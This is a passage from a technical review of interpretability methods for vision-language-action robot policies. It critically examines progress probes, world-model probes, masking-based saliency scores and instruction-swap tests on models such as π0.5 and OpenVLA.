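The policy does not seem to use the information that the probe reads at layer 0. When the researchers shifted the activations to move the probe's reading ahead by a fifth of the episode, the readings of probes at later layers did not change, and the policy's actions did not become more like those from later in the task.

#### Using progress to detect failures

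A reading that the policy ignores can still help someone watching the robot. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, compare the probe's output with a timetable. If successful episodes take *μ* steps on average, the monitor's score at step *t* is

*s* = (probe's reading of *τ*) − (1 − *t*/*μ*)

With *μ* = 100, the timetable gives 0.4 at step 60. If the probe outputs 0.7, the scene looks like one from step 30, and the score is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold.

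The probe needs only successful episodes for training. On 600 simulated episodes, half of them failures, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.909, meaning a randomly chosen failure had a higher peak score than a randomly chosen success about 91 per cent of the time. The AUROC was 0.900 when the researchers trained the probe on three of the six tasks and tested it on the other three. On a real robot arm, the AUROC for telling failed moments from successful ones averaged 0.78 over six tasks. For pouring coffee beans it was 0.26, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, but it was 0.84 when the probe had not trained on that task. The figures for individual tasks are probably unreliable because each task had only 20 episodes.

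Elapsed time may account for some of the simulated result. The score *s* rises with *t* even if the probe's output never changes, and failures probably last longer because an episode counts as a failure when the robot has not succeeded before the time limit. A score based only on elapsed time would be a useful baseline. Elapsed time could not explain the whole result, though, because the result also depends on which model's activations the probe uses. In one comparison, the formula gave an AUROC of 0.93 with activations from π0.5 but 0.61 with those from Robometer, a model that rates robot videos.

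The same comparison included PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built. Its activations gave an *R*² of 0.69 for progress, against 0.83 for π0.5. Robot training seems to have made progress easier to decode, but much of the information was already present in a network that had never controlled a robot. This makes sense if the probe relies on the current scene, which shows how much of the task is done. Neither paper varied the action from a given state to test whether the activations encode its consequences, so progress probes provide no evidence of an effect model.

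### Predicting how the picture will change

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for an effect model more directly. They averaged the vectors of a frame's image patches, as they enter the language model, to obtain one vector *e*ₜ, and defined the change over the next *K* steps as

Δ*e* = *e*ₜ₊ₖ − *e*ₜ

They then trained probes to predict Δ*e* from the activations *a*ₜ at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30. The idea comes from word embeddings, where adding the same difference vector to different words shifts their meanings in the same way. If a probe *f* works, *e*ₜ + *f*(*a*ₜ) approximates the vector of a frame that the network has not yet received. The data came from 66,931 steps in 400 LIBERO episodes. The table gives the best *R*² on the test data for each suite.

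| LIBERO suite | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.137 | 0.246 | 0.465 | 0.621 |
| Object | 0.183 | 0.320 | 0.551 | 0.667 |
| Goal | 0.114 | 0.213 | 0.427 | 0.523 |
| Long | 0.086 | 0.160 | 0.334 | 0.515 |

As a check, Molinari and colleagues retrained the probes on shuffled labels, and all 123 probes with a positive *R*² passed. They also trained baseline probes on *e*ₜ itself to measure how well the current frame predicts the targets before the language model has processed it. The best probes on activations beat the best baseline in every suite and at every horizon. An early checkpoint of OpenVLA showed this advantage less consistently, and versions fine-tuned on LIBERO had a smaller one. The researchers conclude that OpenVLA developed an implicit world model during pretraining.

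#### Why a positive score is not enough

Successive frames are so alike that predicting *e*ₜ₊₁ would be trivial, so subtracting the current frame was meant to make the task harder. But Δ*e* contains −*e*ₜ, so anything that reveals the current frame also predicts part of the change. For example, if the arm is now far to the left of its usual position, it will probably be further right later, however it got there.

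A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Take a quantity that fluctuates around a fixed average, and let *ρ* be the correlation between its values *K* steps apart. The best linear prediction of its change from its current value alone has

*R*² = (1 − *ρ*) / 2

This is 0.05 when *ρ* is 0.9 and 0.25 when *ρ* is 0.5, and it approaches 0.5 as the two frames become unrelated. The score therefore rises with *K* even though the prediction doesn't involve actions. Molinari and colleagues attribute the rise in their scores to less noise over longer intervals, which may also contribute. Shuffling the labels can't distinguish these explanations, because it also removes their dependence on *e*ₜ.

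The baseline probes also receive *e*ₜ, so the important result is how much the activations outperform them. The comparison still favours the activations somewhat. Of the 16 best probes, 12 received both the activations and the embeddings, so they had more inputs than the baseline. Averaging the patches also discards much of the information about what is where, whereas attention can encode the relation between gripper and bowl in the patch vectors before they are averaged. A nonlinear baseline might recover some of this information, but the researchers acknowledge that 400 episodes may be too few to train one well. The margin may mean only that the middle layers put relations within the current image into a form that a linear probe can read.

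Even a large margin would not separate an action's effect from what usually happens next. Suppose the open gripper is just above the bowl, and in every recording it then closes and lifts. A probe can learn that the bowl will be higher 30 steps later, but it can't predict what would happen if the gripper moved left instead, because the action is not one of its inputs. In Pearl's notation, the probe estimates P(change | frame), while an effect model must estimate P(change | frame, do(action)). The paper's theoretical argument has the same limit, since it analyses the sequence of states under one fixed policy.

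### Trying different actions from the same state

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on OpenVLA-OFT. It starts from the hypothesis that a concept in a language model, such as gender, corresponds to a direction in activation space, so a researcher can measure it with a dot product and change it by adding a vector. A robot also has to deal with quantities that depend on its next action. For example, the height of a mug after a movement depends on which movement the robot makes, so one fixed direction cannot give that height while several movements are still possible.

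Jeong and colleagues therefore let the probe's weights depend on the action. They write *x* for the physical state, *λ*(*x*) for the activations, *u* for an action chunk, *F*ᵤ(*x*) for the state after the robot has executed it, and *ψ* for a quantity such as a mug's height. The hypothesis becomes

*ψ*(*F*ᵤ(*x*)) = *λ*(*x*) · *γ*(*u*)

The weights *γ*(*u*) come from the chunk's signature, a list of integrals that describe the action sequence. The simplest entries give the total movement in each direction, and others record the order of the movements.

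One of the paper's examples is a vehicle with forward speed *v*, turning rate *ω* and heading *θ*, whose sideways position *y* changes at the rate *θv*. After a chunk,

new *y* = *y* + *θA* + *B*

where *A* is the distance driven and *B* = ∫∫ *ω*(*t*₁)*v*(*t*₂) d*t*₁d*t*₂, taken over *t*₁ < *t*₂, weights the driving by the turning that came before it. Let the vehicle start with *y* and *θ* at zero, turn at rate 1 for half a second and then drive at speed 1 for half a second. *B* is 0.25, and so is the new *y*. If it drives first and turns afterwards, *B* is zero and the vehicle ends with *y* at zero. The formula is the dot product of (*y*, *θ*, 1), which depends only on the state, and (1, *A*, *B*), which depends only on the action.

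#### What the theorem establishes

Jeong and colleagues prove that such representations exist for a wide class of systems. For any finite set of quantities, any closed and bounded set of starting states and any error greater than zero, there is a finite-dimensional vector *λ*(*x*) from which action-dependent linear probes can predict all the quantities to within that error. The proof requires that the controls enter the equations of motion linearly and that a series expansion of the dynamics converges. Contact is difficult to handle because the construction takes repeated derivatives along the motion, and forces change abruptly when a gripper touches an object such as a mug.

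The theorem is about an ideal representation that could be built from the true state and the laws of motion. It gives no reason to expect that training on demonstrations produces one, and Jeong and colleagues do not claim that it does. In their vehicle simulation, the probe is exact up to rounding error, but they built the representation by hand.

#### What the activations of OpenVLA-OFT contain

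They took the measurements on one LIBERO-Long task, in which the robot puts a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right plate. They ran the policy from 50 starting layouts and took a snapshot every 16 steps. At 404 of the snapshots, they made the intervention that Molinari and colleagues' data lacked: they restored the simulator to that state 32 times, executed the policy's own eight-step action chunk and 31 variations on it, and recorded where the mugs ended up.

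They compared several probes that predict the change in each mug's position, scoring each by *R*² on held-out episodes. One uses only the activations. An additive probe also receives the chunk's signature but gives a movement the same effect in every state. A bilinear probe multiplies activations by signature entries, so a movement's effect can depend on the state.

| Change in position | Activations only | Additive | Bilinear |
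|---|---|---|---|
| White mug, *x* | 0.878 | 0.933 | 0.960 |
| White mug, *y* | 0.806 | 0.895 | 0.959 |
| White mug, height | 0.825 | 0.877 | 0.918 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, *x* | 0.656 | 0.801 | 0.901 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, *y* | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.979 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.813 | 0.864 | 0.923 |

Probes do well from activations alone because the activations determine the policy's own chunk, and the 31 alternatives are variations on it. Including the action improves every score, and letting its effect depend on the state improves them all further. Nonlinear probes add at most about 0.03. A probe of the current height scores only 0.64 and 0.62 for the mugs' heights after the chunk, and adding the bilinear prediction of the change raises these scores to 0.95 and 0.96.

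Jeong and colleagues use data on the effects of actions to infer that the representation encodes what an action will do to the objects, but the probe may be computing those effects itself. Suppose one direction in the activations encodes *g*, which is 1 if the white mug is in the gripper and 0 if it isn't. If the gripper rises by *d*, the mug rises by *g* × *d*, which a bilinear probe can compute. The probe would have learned this rule from thousands of simulated outcomes, and the activations would have supplied only whether the mug was in the gripper. The vehicle example works the same way because its ideal representation is just the current position, the heading and a constant.

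The measurements therefore support the narrower conclusion that OpenVLA-OFT's activations contain the features of the present state that the effects of actions depend on, in a form a linear method can use. This is a stronger result than Lu and colleagues', because the features have to be good enough to predict the outcomes of different actions. But the evidence comes from one task, which the policy had trained on. Researchers could look for an effect model by giving the same bilinear probe the simulator's true object positions and grip status instead of activations. If the activations gave clearly better predictions, they would have to contain more than a description of the scene, such as interactions between gripper and mug that the network had already computed. The paper's comparison probes all use the same activations, so they don't test this.

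The researchers also tested whether changing the activations changes the outcome. They shifted the last layer's activations and computed the new action chunk directly with OpenVLA-OFT's output network. Shifting them along a static probe's direction for gripper height moved the gripper the wrong way, by a median of 4.2 millimetres between the two ends of the range. A direction calculated from the action-dependent probe and the output network raised it by 9.8 millimetres. Across seven quantities, this second method moved the quantity steadily in the intended direction in 138 of 140 states. It finds which actions would raise the gripper and then which activations would produce those actions, so it would work even if OpenVLA-OFT contained no forecast of its own.

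## Masking the image to find what an action depends on

Probes show what a policy's activations contain. An experimenter can test what an action causally depends on without looking inside the network, by hiding part of the camera image and comparing the new action with the old one. Zhang and colleagues developed this idea into a measurement for π0.5. Many researchers instead look at the network's attention weights, which takes less work.

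### Attention maps

An attention map is a heatmap over the camera image that shows how much weight the positions that produce the action give to each image patch. Making one takes only a single run of the policy. *WorldGuide* (2026), which pairs a VLA policy with a learned world model, includes maps with most of the weight on the gripper and the objects it handles, and little on wall tiles and countertops. The paper presents this as evidence of "strong immunity to visual distractor noise".

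A low attention weight on an image patch is weak evidence that the action doesn't depend on that patch. The weight determines how strongly the patch's vector contributes to the attention output, but the effect on the action also depends on what the vector contains. A patch with a small weight can change which of two movements the policy chooses if later layers are sensitive to the patch's contents.

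Image information can also reach the action indirectly. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, blocked particular attention connections while policies performed LIBERO tasks. When they stopped OpenVLA's action tokens from attending to any image patch, the policy still succeeded in 44 per cent of LIBERO-Spatial episodes, compared with 75.5 per cent normally. Success fell to zero when they blocked attention between the words and the patches. Information from the image probably passes to the text positions and from there to the action tokens. A map of attention from action tokens to patches does not show this route.

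π0.5 depends more on the direct route. Its success on the same suite fell from 98.5 per cent to zero when Shi and colleagues cut the connection from image to action. But this intervention removes the whole picture at once, so it can't show which parts of the picture matter.

Attention maps can still provide useful hints. Jiang and colleagues found that attention could stay on a scene's usual target after the instruction named another object, which is consistent with the robot's mistaken reach. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that attention moved from the target and gripper towards the background in runs with what the paper calls state hallucination, compared with normal runs. That shift may have caused the errors, or the errors may have put the arm in an unusual position, changing the camera image and therefore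 the attention. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an intervention on the image.

### From RISE to the Interventional Significance Score

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced a masking method for image classifiers that needs no access to weights or activations. It feeds the classifier many copies of a picture with random parts blacked out and records the score for a label such as "cat". *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a pixel's importance in this method is essentially the average score over the masks that leave it visible.

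A robot policy has no label score, so Zhang and colleagues measure how far the action moves. Their procedure for one moment of an episode is as follows:

1. Run the policy on the original images and store its action chunk, *a*\*.
2. Lay a 7 × 7 grid over the image and keep each cell visible with probability *p*, independently of the others.
3. Replace the hidden cells with the same areas from a blurred copy of the image.
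4. Run the policy on the result and compute the squared difference between the new chunk and *a*\*.
5. Add this difference to the running total of every pixel that the mask hid.
6. Repeat with *N* masks and divide each total by *N*(1 − *p*), the number of masks expected to hide any given pixel.

The result is each pixel's Interventional Significance Score (ISS). The researchers used 100 masks and *p* = 0.3. They computed the scores at intervals through an episode and interpolated between them.

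Hiding many cells at once can reveal dependence that hiding them one at a time would miss. Suppose a policy can locate a cup from either its rim or its handle, and the squared change in its action is 4 only when both are hidden. Hiding one cell at a time would give both a score of zero. With random masks and a keep probability of 0.5, half the masks that hide the rim also hide the handle, and vice versa, so each scores 2. An irrelevant cell scores 1, because a quarter of the masks that hide it also hide both parts of the cup.

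Computing a set of scores with 100 masks took 5.18 seconds on Zhang and colleagues' hardware, about 66 times as long as one ordinary run of π0.5, which took 0.079 seconds. The time grows in proportion to the number of masks, so hiding each of the 768 image tokens from three cameras in turn would take about 40 seconds at the same speed per run. The robot needed a new action chunk every 0.4 seconds, so the method is suitable for analysing recordings but too slow for monitoring a moving robot.

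#### What the average estimates

Let *m*ᵢ be 1 if a mask leaves patch *i* visible and 0 if it hides it, and let *L*(*m*) be the squared change in the action under mask *m*. The quantity of interest is the expected change when patch *i* is hidden and chance decides about the rest:

Ψᵢ = E[*L*(*m*) | *m*ᵢ = 0]

The estimate from *N* masks is

ISSᵢ = (1 / (*N*(1 − *p*))) × Σₖ (1 − *m*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾) *L*(*m*⁽ᵏ⁾)

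The factor 1 − *m*ᵢ is zero whenever patch *i* is visible, so only the masks that hide it contribute. A mask hides the patch with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected contribution of one mask is

E[(1 − *m*ᵢ) *L*(*m*)] = (1 − *p*) × E[*L*(*m*) | *m*ᵢ = 0] = (1 − *p*)Ψᵢ

Adding *N* such terms and dividing by *N*(1 − *p*) gives Ψᵢ. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many sets of masks is correct, though the score from any one set may be too high or too low.

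Dividing by the number of masks that hid the patch would not introduce bias here, although Zhang and colleagues chose the fixed denominator out of concern that it would. Each mask that hides patch *i* has an expected loss of Ψᵢ, so a plain average over those masks is also unbiased as long as there is at least one, which is practically certain with 100 masks. The fixed denominator can also add noise. At *p* = 0.3, 100 masks hide a patch 70 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so a patch can score 6 or 7 per cent too high just because the masks happened to hide it more often.

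The proof also concerns a slightly different quantity from the formal definition of ISS, which replaces a single token and leaves the others intact, whereas Ψᵢ averages over pictures with many hidden patches. The cup's handle scores zero by the definition and 2 by the algorithm. The proof also describes *L* as the distance from the correct action, while the algorithm measures the distance from the policy's own action on the full image. If a misleading wall makes the policy reach for the wrong place, hiding the wall could reduce the first distance but would increase the second. ISS as computed measures sensitivity and doesn't show whether the original action was right.

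The proof also assumes that the mask alone determines *L*. With π0.5, the starting noise raises the score of every patch unless the experimenter reuses the same noise for every run.

#### A worked example with three patches

Suppose an image has three patches, showing a cup, a wall and a table. Hiding the cup adds 4 to the loss, hiding the wall adds 1 and hiding the table adds nothing. If each patch is kept with probability 0.5, the eight possible masks are equally likely, and each patch is hidden in four of them.

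| Hidden patch | Loss in the four masks that hide it | ISS | ISS minus mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Wall | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Table | 0, 1, 4, 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The table scores 2.5 even though the action doesn't depend on it, because the masks that hide the table often hide the cup or the wall too. The mean loss over all eight masks is also 2.5, so subtracting it gives the table the correct score of zero. Zhang and colleagues don't subtract the mean because doing so wouldn't change the order of the patches. That is true, but the uncorrected scores distort the patches' relative effects. The cup scores only one and a half times as high as the wall, although its effect is four times as large.

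The distortion grows as the masks hide more of the image. With a keep probability of 0.3, the scores are 4.7, 3.8 and 3.5, so the patches look more alike even though the policy is the same.

#### Squared error in place of KL divergence

The formal definition of ISS compares distributions of actions instead of single actions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Zhang and colleagues replace it with squared error by assuming that the policy's actions follow a Gaussian distribution with the same fixed spread σ in every direction, whatever the image. If the mean action is *μ*₁ for the full image and *μ*₂ for the masked one, then

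KL = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² / (2σ²)

The divergence is proportional to the squared distance between the means, so ranking patches by either gives the same order.

π0.5 does not output a Gaussian distribution. Flow matching can produce distributions with several peaks, which happens when a task has several good solutions. Suppose a jar blocks the arm's path and the policy goes left (−1) or right (+1) equally often. Two runs on the same image then have a squared difference of 4 half the time, or 2 on average, although the KL divergence is zero. The opposite error is also possible. If hiding a patch made the arm go straight into the jar every time, the mean action would still be 0, so a comparison of means would find no change in a policy that had become much worse.

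The researchers acknowledge this and limit the claim to tasks in which the policy follows one dominant path. This excludes cases in which an instruction could refer to either of two cups, or an arm could grasp a handle from either side. The researchers plot the gripper's paths in four tasks to illustrate the assumption.

### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

A heatmap for every moment of every episode is too much to inspect by eye, so Zhang and colleagues summarise it in one number. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 tasks from AGNOSTOS, a benchmark of 41 simulated tasks, and replayed the episodes in the simulator, which can identify the object behind every pixel. This let them mark the nuisance region in each image. The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is

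NMR@*k* = (pixels in the top *k*% by ISS that lie in the nuisance region) / (pixels in the top *k*%)

In an image of 10,000 pixels, the top 10 per cent is 1,000 pixels. If 170 of them show the wall, NMR@10 is 0.17. Zhang and colleagues give the same figure as the average for an example episode on their project page.

The formal definition of the top *k* per cent differs from the computation. It takes the highest-scoring tokens that together account for *k* per cent of the total score. Suppose ten patches score 30, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5. The top 30 per cent is one patch by the definition and three by the computation. An appendix gives another formula, the share of the total score that falls in the nuisance region. Both formulas based on totals are affected by the failure to subtract the mean. In the cup example, the wall has 30 per cent of the total before the mean is subtracted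 and 20 per cent afterwards. Counting top pixels avoids this problem, so the computed version is better, although "mass" no longer describes it.

NMR is hard to compare between scenes because it depends on how much of the image is nuisance. A heatmap of random numbers would have an NMR of about 0.8 if the wall and clutter filled 80 per cent of the image, and about 0.2 if they filled 20 per cent. In Zhang and colleagues' example of closing a jar, NMR@10 under four kinds of disturbance ranged from 0.02 to 0.15 for the wrist camera and from 0.24 to 0.56 for the front camera, even though the same policy controlled the arm. The wrist camera is close to the gripper and jar, so its image probably contains less background. The amount of background also differs between tasks, which could affect the correlation of −0.77 that the researchers report between NMR and task success. Dividing NMR by the nuisance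 region's share of the image would give a fairer comparison.

#### What counts as relevant

The researchers justify their division of the image with Pearl's concept of the Markov blanket. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest uninformative about it. The researchers stipulate that the robot, the task objects and the supporting surfaces form the Markov blanket of an ideal expert's action, but no experiment or derivation in the paper establishes this.

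The assumption that actions should not depend on the nuisance region can be wrong in particular scenes. The region includes distractor objects, but a careful expert has to steer around a bottle between the gripper and the cup. It also includes reflections and lighting, and the gripper's shadow on the table can help to judge its height from a single camera. Zhang and colleagues call any dependence on the nuisance region a "causal hallucination", but that term would not fit a policy that used the shadow to judge height.

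The relevant regions are also broad, so a low NMR means that a policy ignores the wall but not that it uses the cup. The table counts as relevant because it supports the objects, so a policy that had learned to recognise one particular tablecloth could have a low NMR and still fail when someone changed the cloth. The robot's own arm counts as relevant too. A policy could ignore every object and repeat a memorised movement, using the arm's pose to tell how far it had got. Its actions would depend only on the pixels of the arm, so an accurate heatmap would give it an NMR of zero.

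### What blurring removes

The formal definition and the algorithm also mask the input differently. Under the definition, a token is replaced with the average token from the training data, while the algorithm blurs pixels before the image enters the network.

Blurring a red cup leaves its colour and rough position visible. A policy that finds the cup by its colour may therefore barely change its action, while one that relies on the edge of the handle changes its action a lot. This makes ISS a better measure of dependence on fine detail than of dependence on colour and rough position.

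Blurring has a serious limitation for finding shortcuts, because it leaves a plain green wall almost unchanged. If a policy recognises the room by the wall's colour and chooses its movement accordingly, blurring the wall will barely change the action, and the test will attribute almost none of the decision to the wall. The scene-reading policy from the two-room example could pass this test if the wallpaper had no pattern. Replacing the wall with one from another room would reveal the dependence.

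An average of many token vectors need not resemble any of them, just as the average of many photographs is a grey blur. Replacing a token with the average may therefore take the input outside the range of valid tokens, although Zhang and colleagues say it does not. The vision encoder also mixes information between patches before it passes them to the language model, so removing one token at that stage would leave traces of the same object in neighbouring tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that objects are more clearly separated in tokens than in pixels, but their experiments use masks and region labels that are both based on pixels.

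The coarse grid also makes it harder to separate regions. Each cell covers about 2 per cent of the image, so a cell containing a small jar may include some wall. The mask hides both together, so the wall pixels receive part of the score that is due to the jar. NMR may therefore be too high for tasks with small objects.

Even the amount of blurring is uncertain. The algorithm and the proof treat *p* as the probability of keeping a cell, so *p* = 0.3 blurs about 70 per cent of the image. In the experiments with different settings, *p* is labelled the mask ratio, which would mean blurring 30 per cent. The results don't show which meaning is correct. Blurring more of the image should normally change the action more, but with 50 masks the average change was between 0.0049 and 0.0055 at every value of *p* from 0.1 to 0.5, with no steady rise or fall.

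The researchers chose 100 masks and *p* = 0.3 because this combination changed the action least. This is an odd reason, because the method relies on masks changing the action. The number of masks also should not affect the average change, since each mask is drawn independently. Yet at *p* = 0.3 the reported average fell from 5.5 thousandths with 50 masks to 3.7 with 100, then rose to 5.3 with 200. It would be more useful to check whether two separate sets of masks produce the same heatmap.

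### Tests of the heatmaps

Zhang and colleagues compared ISS with two heatmaps that take less compute. One uses attention, and the other uses token norm, the length of each patch's vector, assuming that longer vectors have more influence. Both come from π0.5's vision encoder, which processes the image before the network combines it with the instruction. The attention heatmap is therefore the same whether the robot is looking for a cup or a jar. Maps of attention from the action to the image, like those in *WorldGuide*, would have been a stronger baseline.

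#### Robustness

The first comparison tested whether a heatmap stays the same when irrelevant parts of the image change. The researchers added random noise to those parts in 200 episodes and measured the cosine similarity between the heatmaps before and after. Cosine similarity is 1 when two maps are proportional.

| Heatmap | Cosine similarity | Change in action |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.995 | 0.002 |
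| Attention | 0.959 | 0.002 |
| Token norm | 0.999 | 0.011 |

The paper concludes that ISS has the best combination of a stable map and a stable action, though token norm did slightly better on map stability alone. The difference in the last column is puzzling, because the change in the action depends on the policy and the noise, not on which heatmap is drawn afterwards.

The episodes were also favourable, because the researchers had first added noise to whole images and kept only the 5 per cent of episodes in which the action changed least. A high cosine similarity is also easy to achieve when every pixel has a large positive score. In the three-patch example, swapping the scores of the cup and the wall would reverse the conclusion about what the policy relies on, but the cosine similarity between the original and swapped maps would still be 0.94. Subtracting the mean loss first would lower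 it to 0.47.

#### Fidelity

The second comparison concerned fidelity, which is how well a heatmap reflects what the policy depends on. In 1,000 episodes, the researchers altered the nuisance regions in three ways, by adding texture, warping shapes and blurring random patches. For each kind of alteration, they correlated the change in the heatmap with the change in the action. The correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40 for token norm.

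ISS did best in all three cases, but the test is biased towards it. The test measures the squared change in the action, and ISS is an average of squared changes in the action. When an alteration moves the policy's action, it also moves the reference point *a*\* from which every ISS score is calculated. Attention and token norm in the vision encoder are not calculated from the action. The patch test is even more similar to ISS, because it uses the same grid, blurring and value of *p*.

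The test also does not check whether changing a high-scoring region affects the action more than changing a low-scoring one, which is the most important property of a heatmap. *RISE*, by Petsiuk and colleagues, tests this for image classifiers with a deletion score. The procedure, described in the supplementary material, removes pixels in order of importance, a few at a time, and records the classifier's output after each step. If the map is good, the output falls quickly. For a robot policy, one could hide the highest-scoring cells first and see how quickly the action changes compared with hiding cells in random order. A better test would use a different kind of change from the one that produced the scores, such as rendering the scene again with another wall or cup.

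#### An independent test on navigation policies

Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, tested ISS against human annotations, a criterion that does not involve the action. They studied four policies that guide a robot through a building using written directions. At 200 decision points, people marked the parts of the image important for the next move. The researchers then measured what share of each heatmap's highest-scoring pixels fell inside the marked areas. They compared ISS with integrated gradients, which adds up the output's response to small changes as the input goes from a corrupted version to the original.

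| Policy | ISS, top 1% | Gradients, top 1% | ISS, top 50% | Gradients, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

ISS heatmaps better matched people's choices of the most important pixels, clearly so for three of the four policies, but the advantage disappeared when the comparison included half the image. This result from a separate group is useful support for ISS, but people marked what should matter, and a policy may rely on something else. If a policy used the carpet to find its way, an accurate heatmap would score badly on this test. Makowski and colleagues interpret the moderate scores as a sign that the policies are about as sensitive to irrelevant cues as to relevant ones, which assumes that the heatmaps are accurate.

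They also show why a change in one action is a poor guide to the outcome of a whole episode. The researchers blurred part of the policies' memory of earlier images. This changed CorrectNav's individual actions substantially, but its success rate fell only from 56 to 36 per cent when they blurred 90 per cent of the images. AwareVLN's actions were less sensitive, yet its success rate fell from 58 to 16 per cent. The two policies' sensitivity scores are not strictly comparable, because they plan different numbers of steps ahead. The result is still plausible, because a robot can correct a large deviation at the next step, while small deviations in the same direction can add up. ISS for π0.5 is a similarly poor guide to whole episodes, because Zhang and colleagues compute it from recorded images and never carry out the altered actions.

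### Depending on the cup and responding to its position

Even a perfect heatmap would not show how the action depends on the cup. ISS sums the squared change in the action, which discards the direction of the change. Suppose a cup stands 10 centimetres to the left of the gripper, and three policies each move the gripper 10 centimetres to the left. All three keep it still when a mask hides the cup. The table gives the distance each policy moves the gripper to the left.

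| Policy | Cup at 10 cm | Cup hidden | Cup moved to 15 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cup | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Makes a memorised movement if it detects a cup | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Responds to the cup's position in the wrong direction | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Hiding the cup changes each policy's action by 10 centimetres, so the cup contributes equally to all three ISS maps. If none of the policies depends on the wall, all three also have the same NMR. But only the first policy will pick up the cup after someone moves it.

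Masking changes whether the policy can see the cup, but the task requires a response to where the cup is. In Pearl's notation, the experimenter has estimated P(movement | do(cup hidden)) and needs P(movement | do(cup at *c*)) for several positions *c*. To test this, the experimenter can move the cup a known distance, keep everything else the same, and divide the change in the movement by the change in the cup's position. The ratio is 1 for the policy that follows the cup, 0 for the policy that repeats a memorised movement, and −1 for the policy that responds the wrong way. The ratio may vary with the distance, since a policy can follow the cup within the range of positions in its training data but return to a familiar spot when the cup is outside that range.

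This test is easy to run in a simulator, and every picture shows a complete cup on a table, so it avoids the unfamiliar look of a blurred image. The soup policy from Grant and colleagues' study could have had a high ISS on the basket and a low NMR and still have missed the basket once it moved.

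## Changing the instruction while the scene stays fixed

Moving a cup tests whether a policy's action depends on an object's position. To test whether it depends on the instruction, the experimenter leaves every object in place and changes the words. In Pearl's notation, this estimates P(object fetched | scene, do(instruction)) for several instructions in one scene. When "ketchup" is replaced with "milk", the arm should fetch the milk if the policy chooses based on the instruction, but fetch the ketchup both times if it chooses based on the scene.

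The object named in the new instruction has to be visible and within reach, because a failure to fetch an absent object wouldn't show whether the policy uses language. Recording where the arm goes when it fails also helps distinguish poor execution from the wrong choice of object. If the task is to put the milk in the basket, reaching for the milk and dropping it is a failure of execution, whereas neatly putting the ketchup in the basket shows that the robot has the skill but chose the wrong object.

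### Asking for another object

Jiang and colleagues ran this test on two VLA policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA. In each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, they named, one at a time, the five objects that the benchmark's instruction doesn't mention. They kept the starting layout, the robot's pose and the rest of the instruction ("pick up the … and place it in the basket") the same. All the objects appear in the training data. The researchers repeated the test with the two VLA policies on a real robot, using six arrangements of the same six objects.

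They recorded whether the arm made a committed approach to an object and whether it completed the task with that object. The table gives percentages of trials.

| Policy | Approached requested object | Completed requested task | Approached original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
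| Fast-WAM, simulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

A policy that picked one of the six objects at random would approach the requested one in about 17 per cent of trials. All the policies did worse, because they consistently went to the object paired with that scene in training. The real-robot figures are consistent with 120 trials per policy, which would mean that π0.5 completed the requested task seven times and GR00T four times.

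Changing the object named in the instruction disrupted π0.5's original movement in a fair number of trials, but did not send the arm to the new object. With the original instruction, π0.5 completes 98.2 per cent of LIBERO-Object trials. When the instruction named a different object, it still approached the original object in 86.5 per cent of trials, but completed the original task in only 69.5 per cent.

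### How much the scene gives away

Jiang and colleagues also corrupted the instructions without naming another possible task. In one condition they replaced object names with random nouns such as "volcano", and in another they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, for example one about a rusty trophy next to a cloud. A trial still counted as a success only if the policy completed the original task. With the correct instruction, the policies did so in 92 to 100 per cent of trials.

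| LIBERO suite | Instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Fast-WAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | random nouns | 99.0 | 96.6 | 73.6 | 90.4 |
| Spatial | random sentence | 66.4 | 53.2 | 37.4 | 75.2 |
| Object | random nouns | 96.6 | 94.4 | 92.6 | 83.4 |
| Object | random sentence | 64.9 | 52.8 | 87.0 | 49.2 |
| Goal | random nouns | 81.5 | 75.2 | 49.0 | 61.4 |
| Goal | random sentence | 11.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
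| Long | random nouns | 94.2 | 87.4 | 82.2 | 89.6 |
| Long | random sentence | 78.6 | 59.6 | 47.6 | 79.8 |

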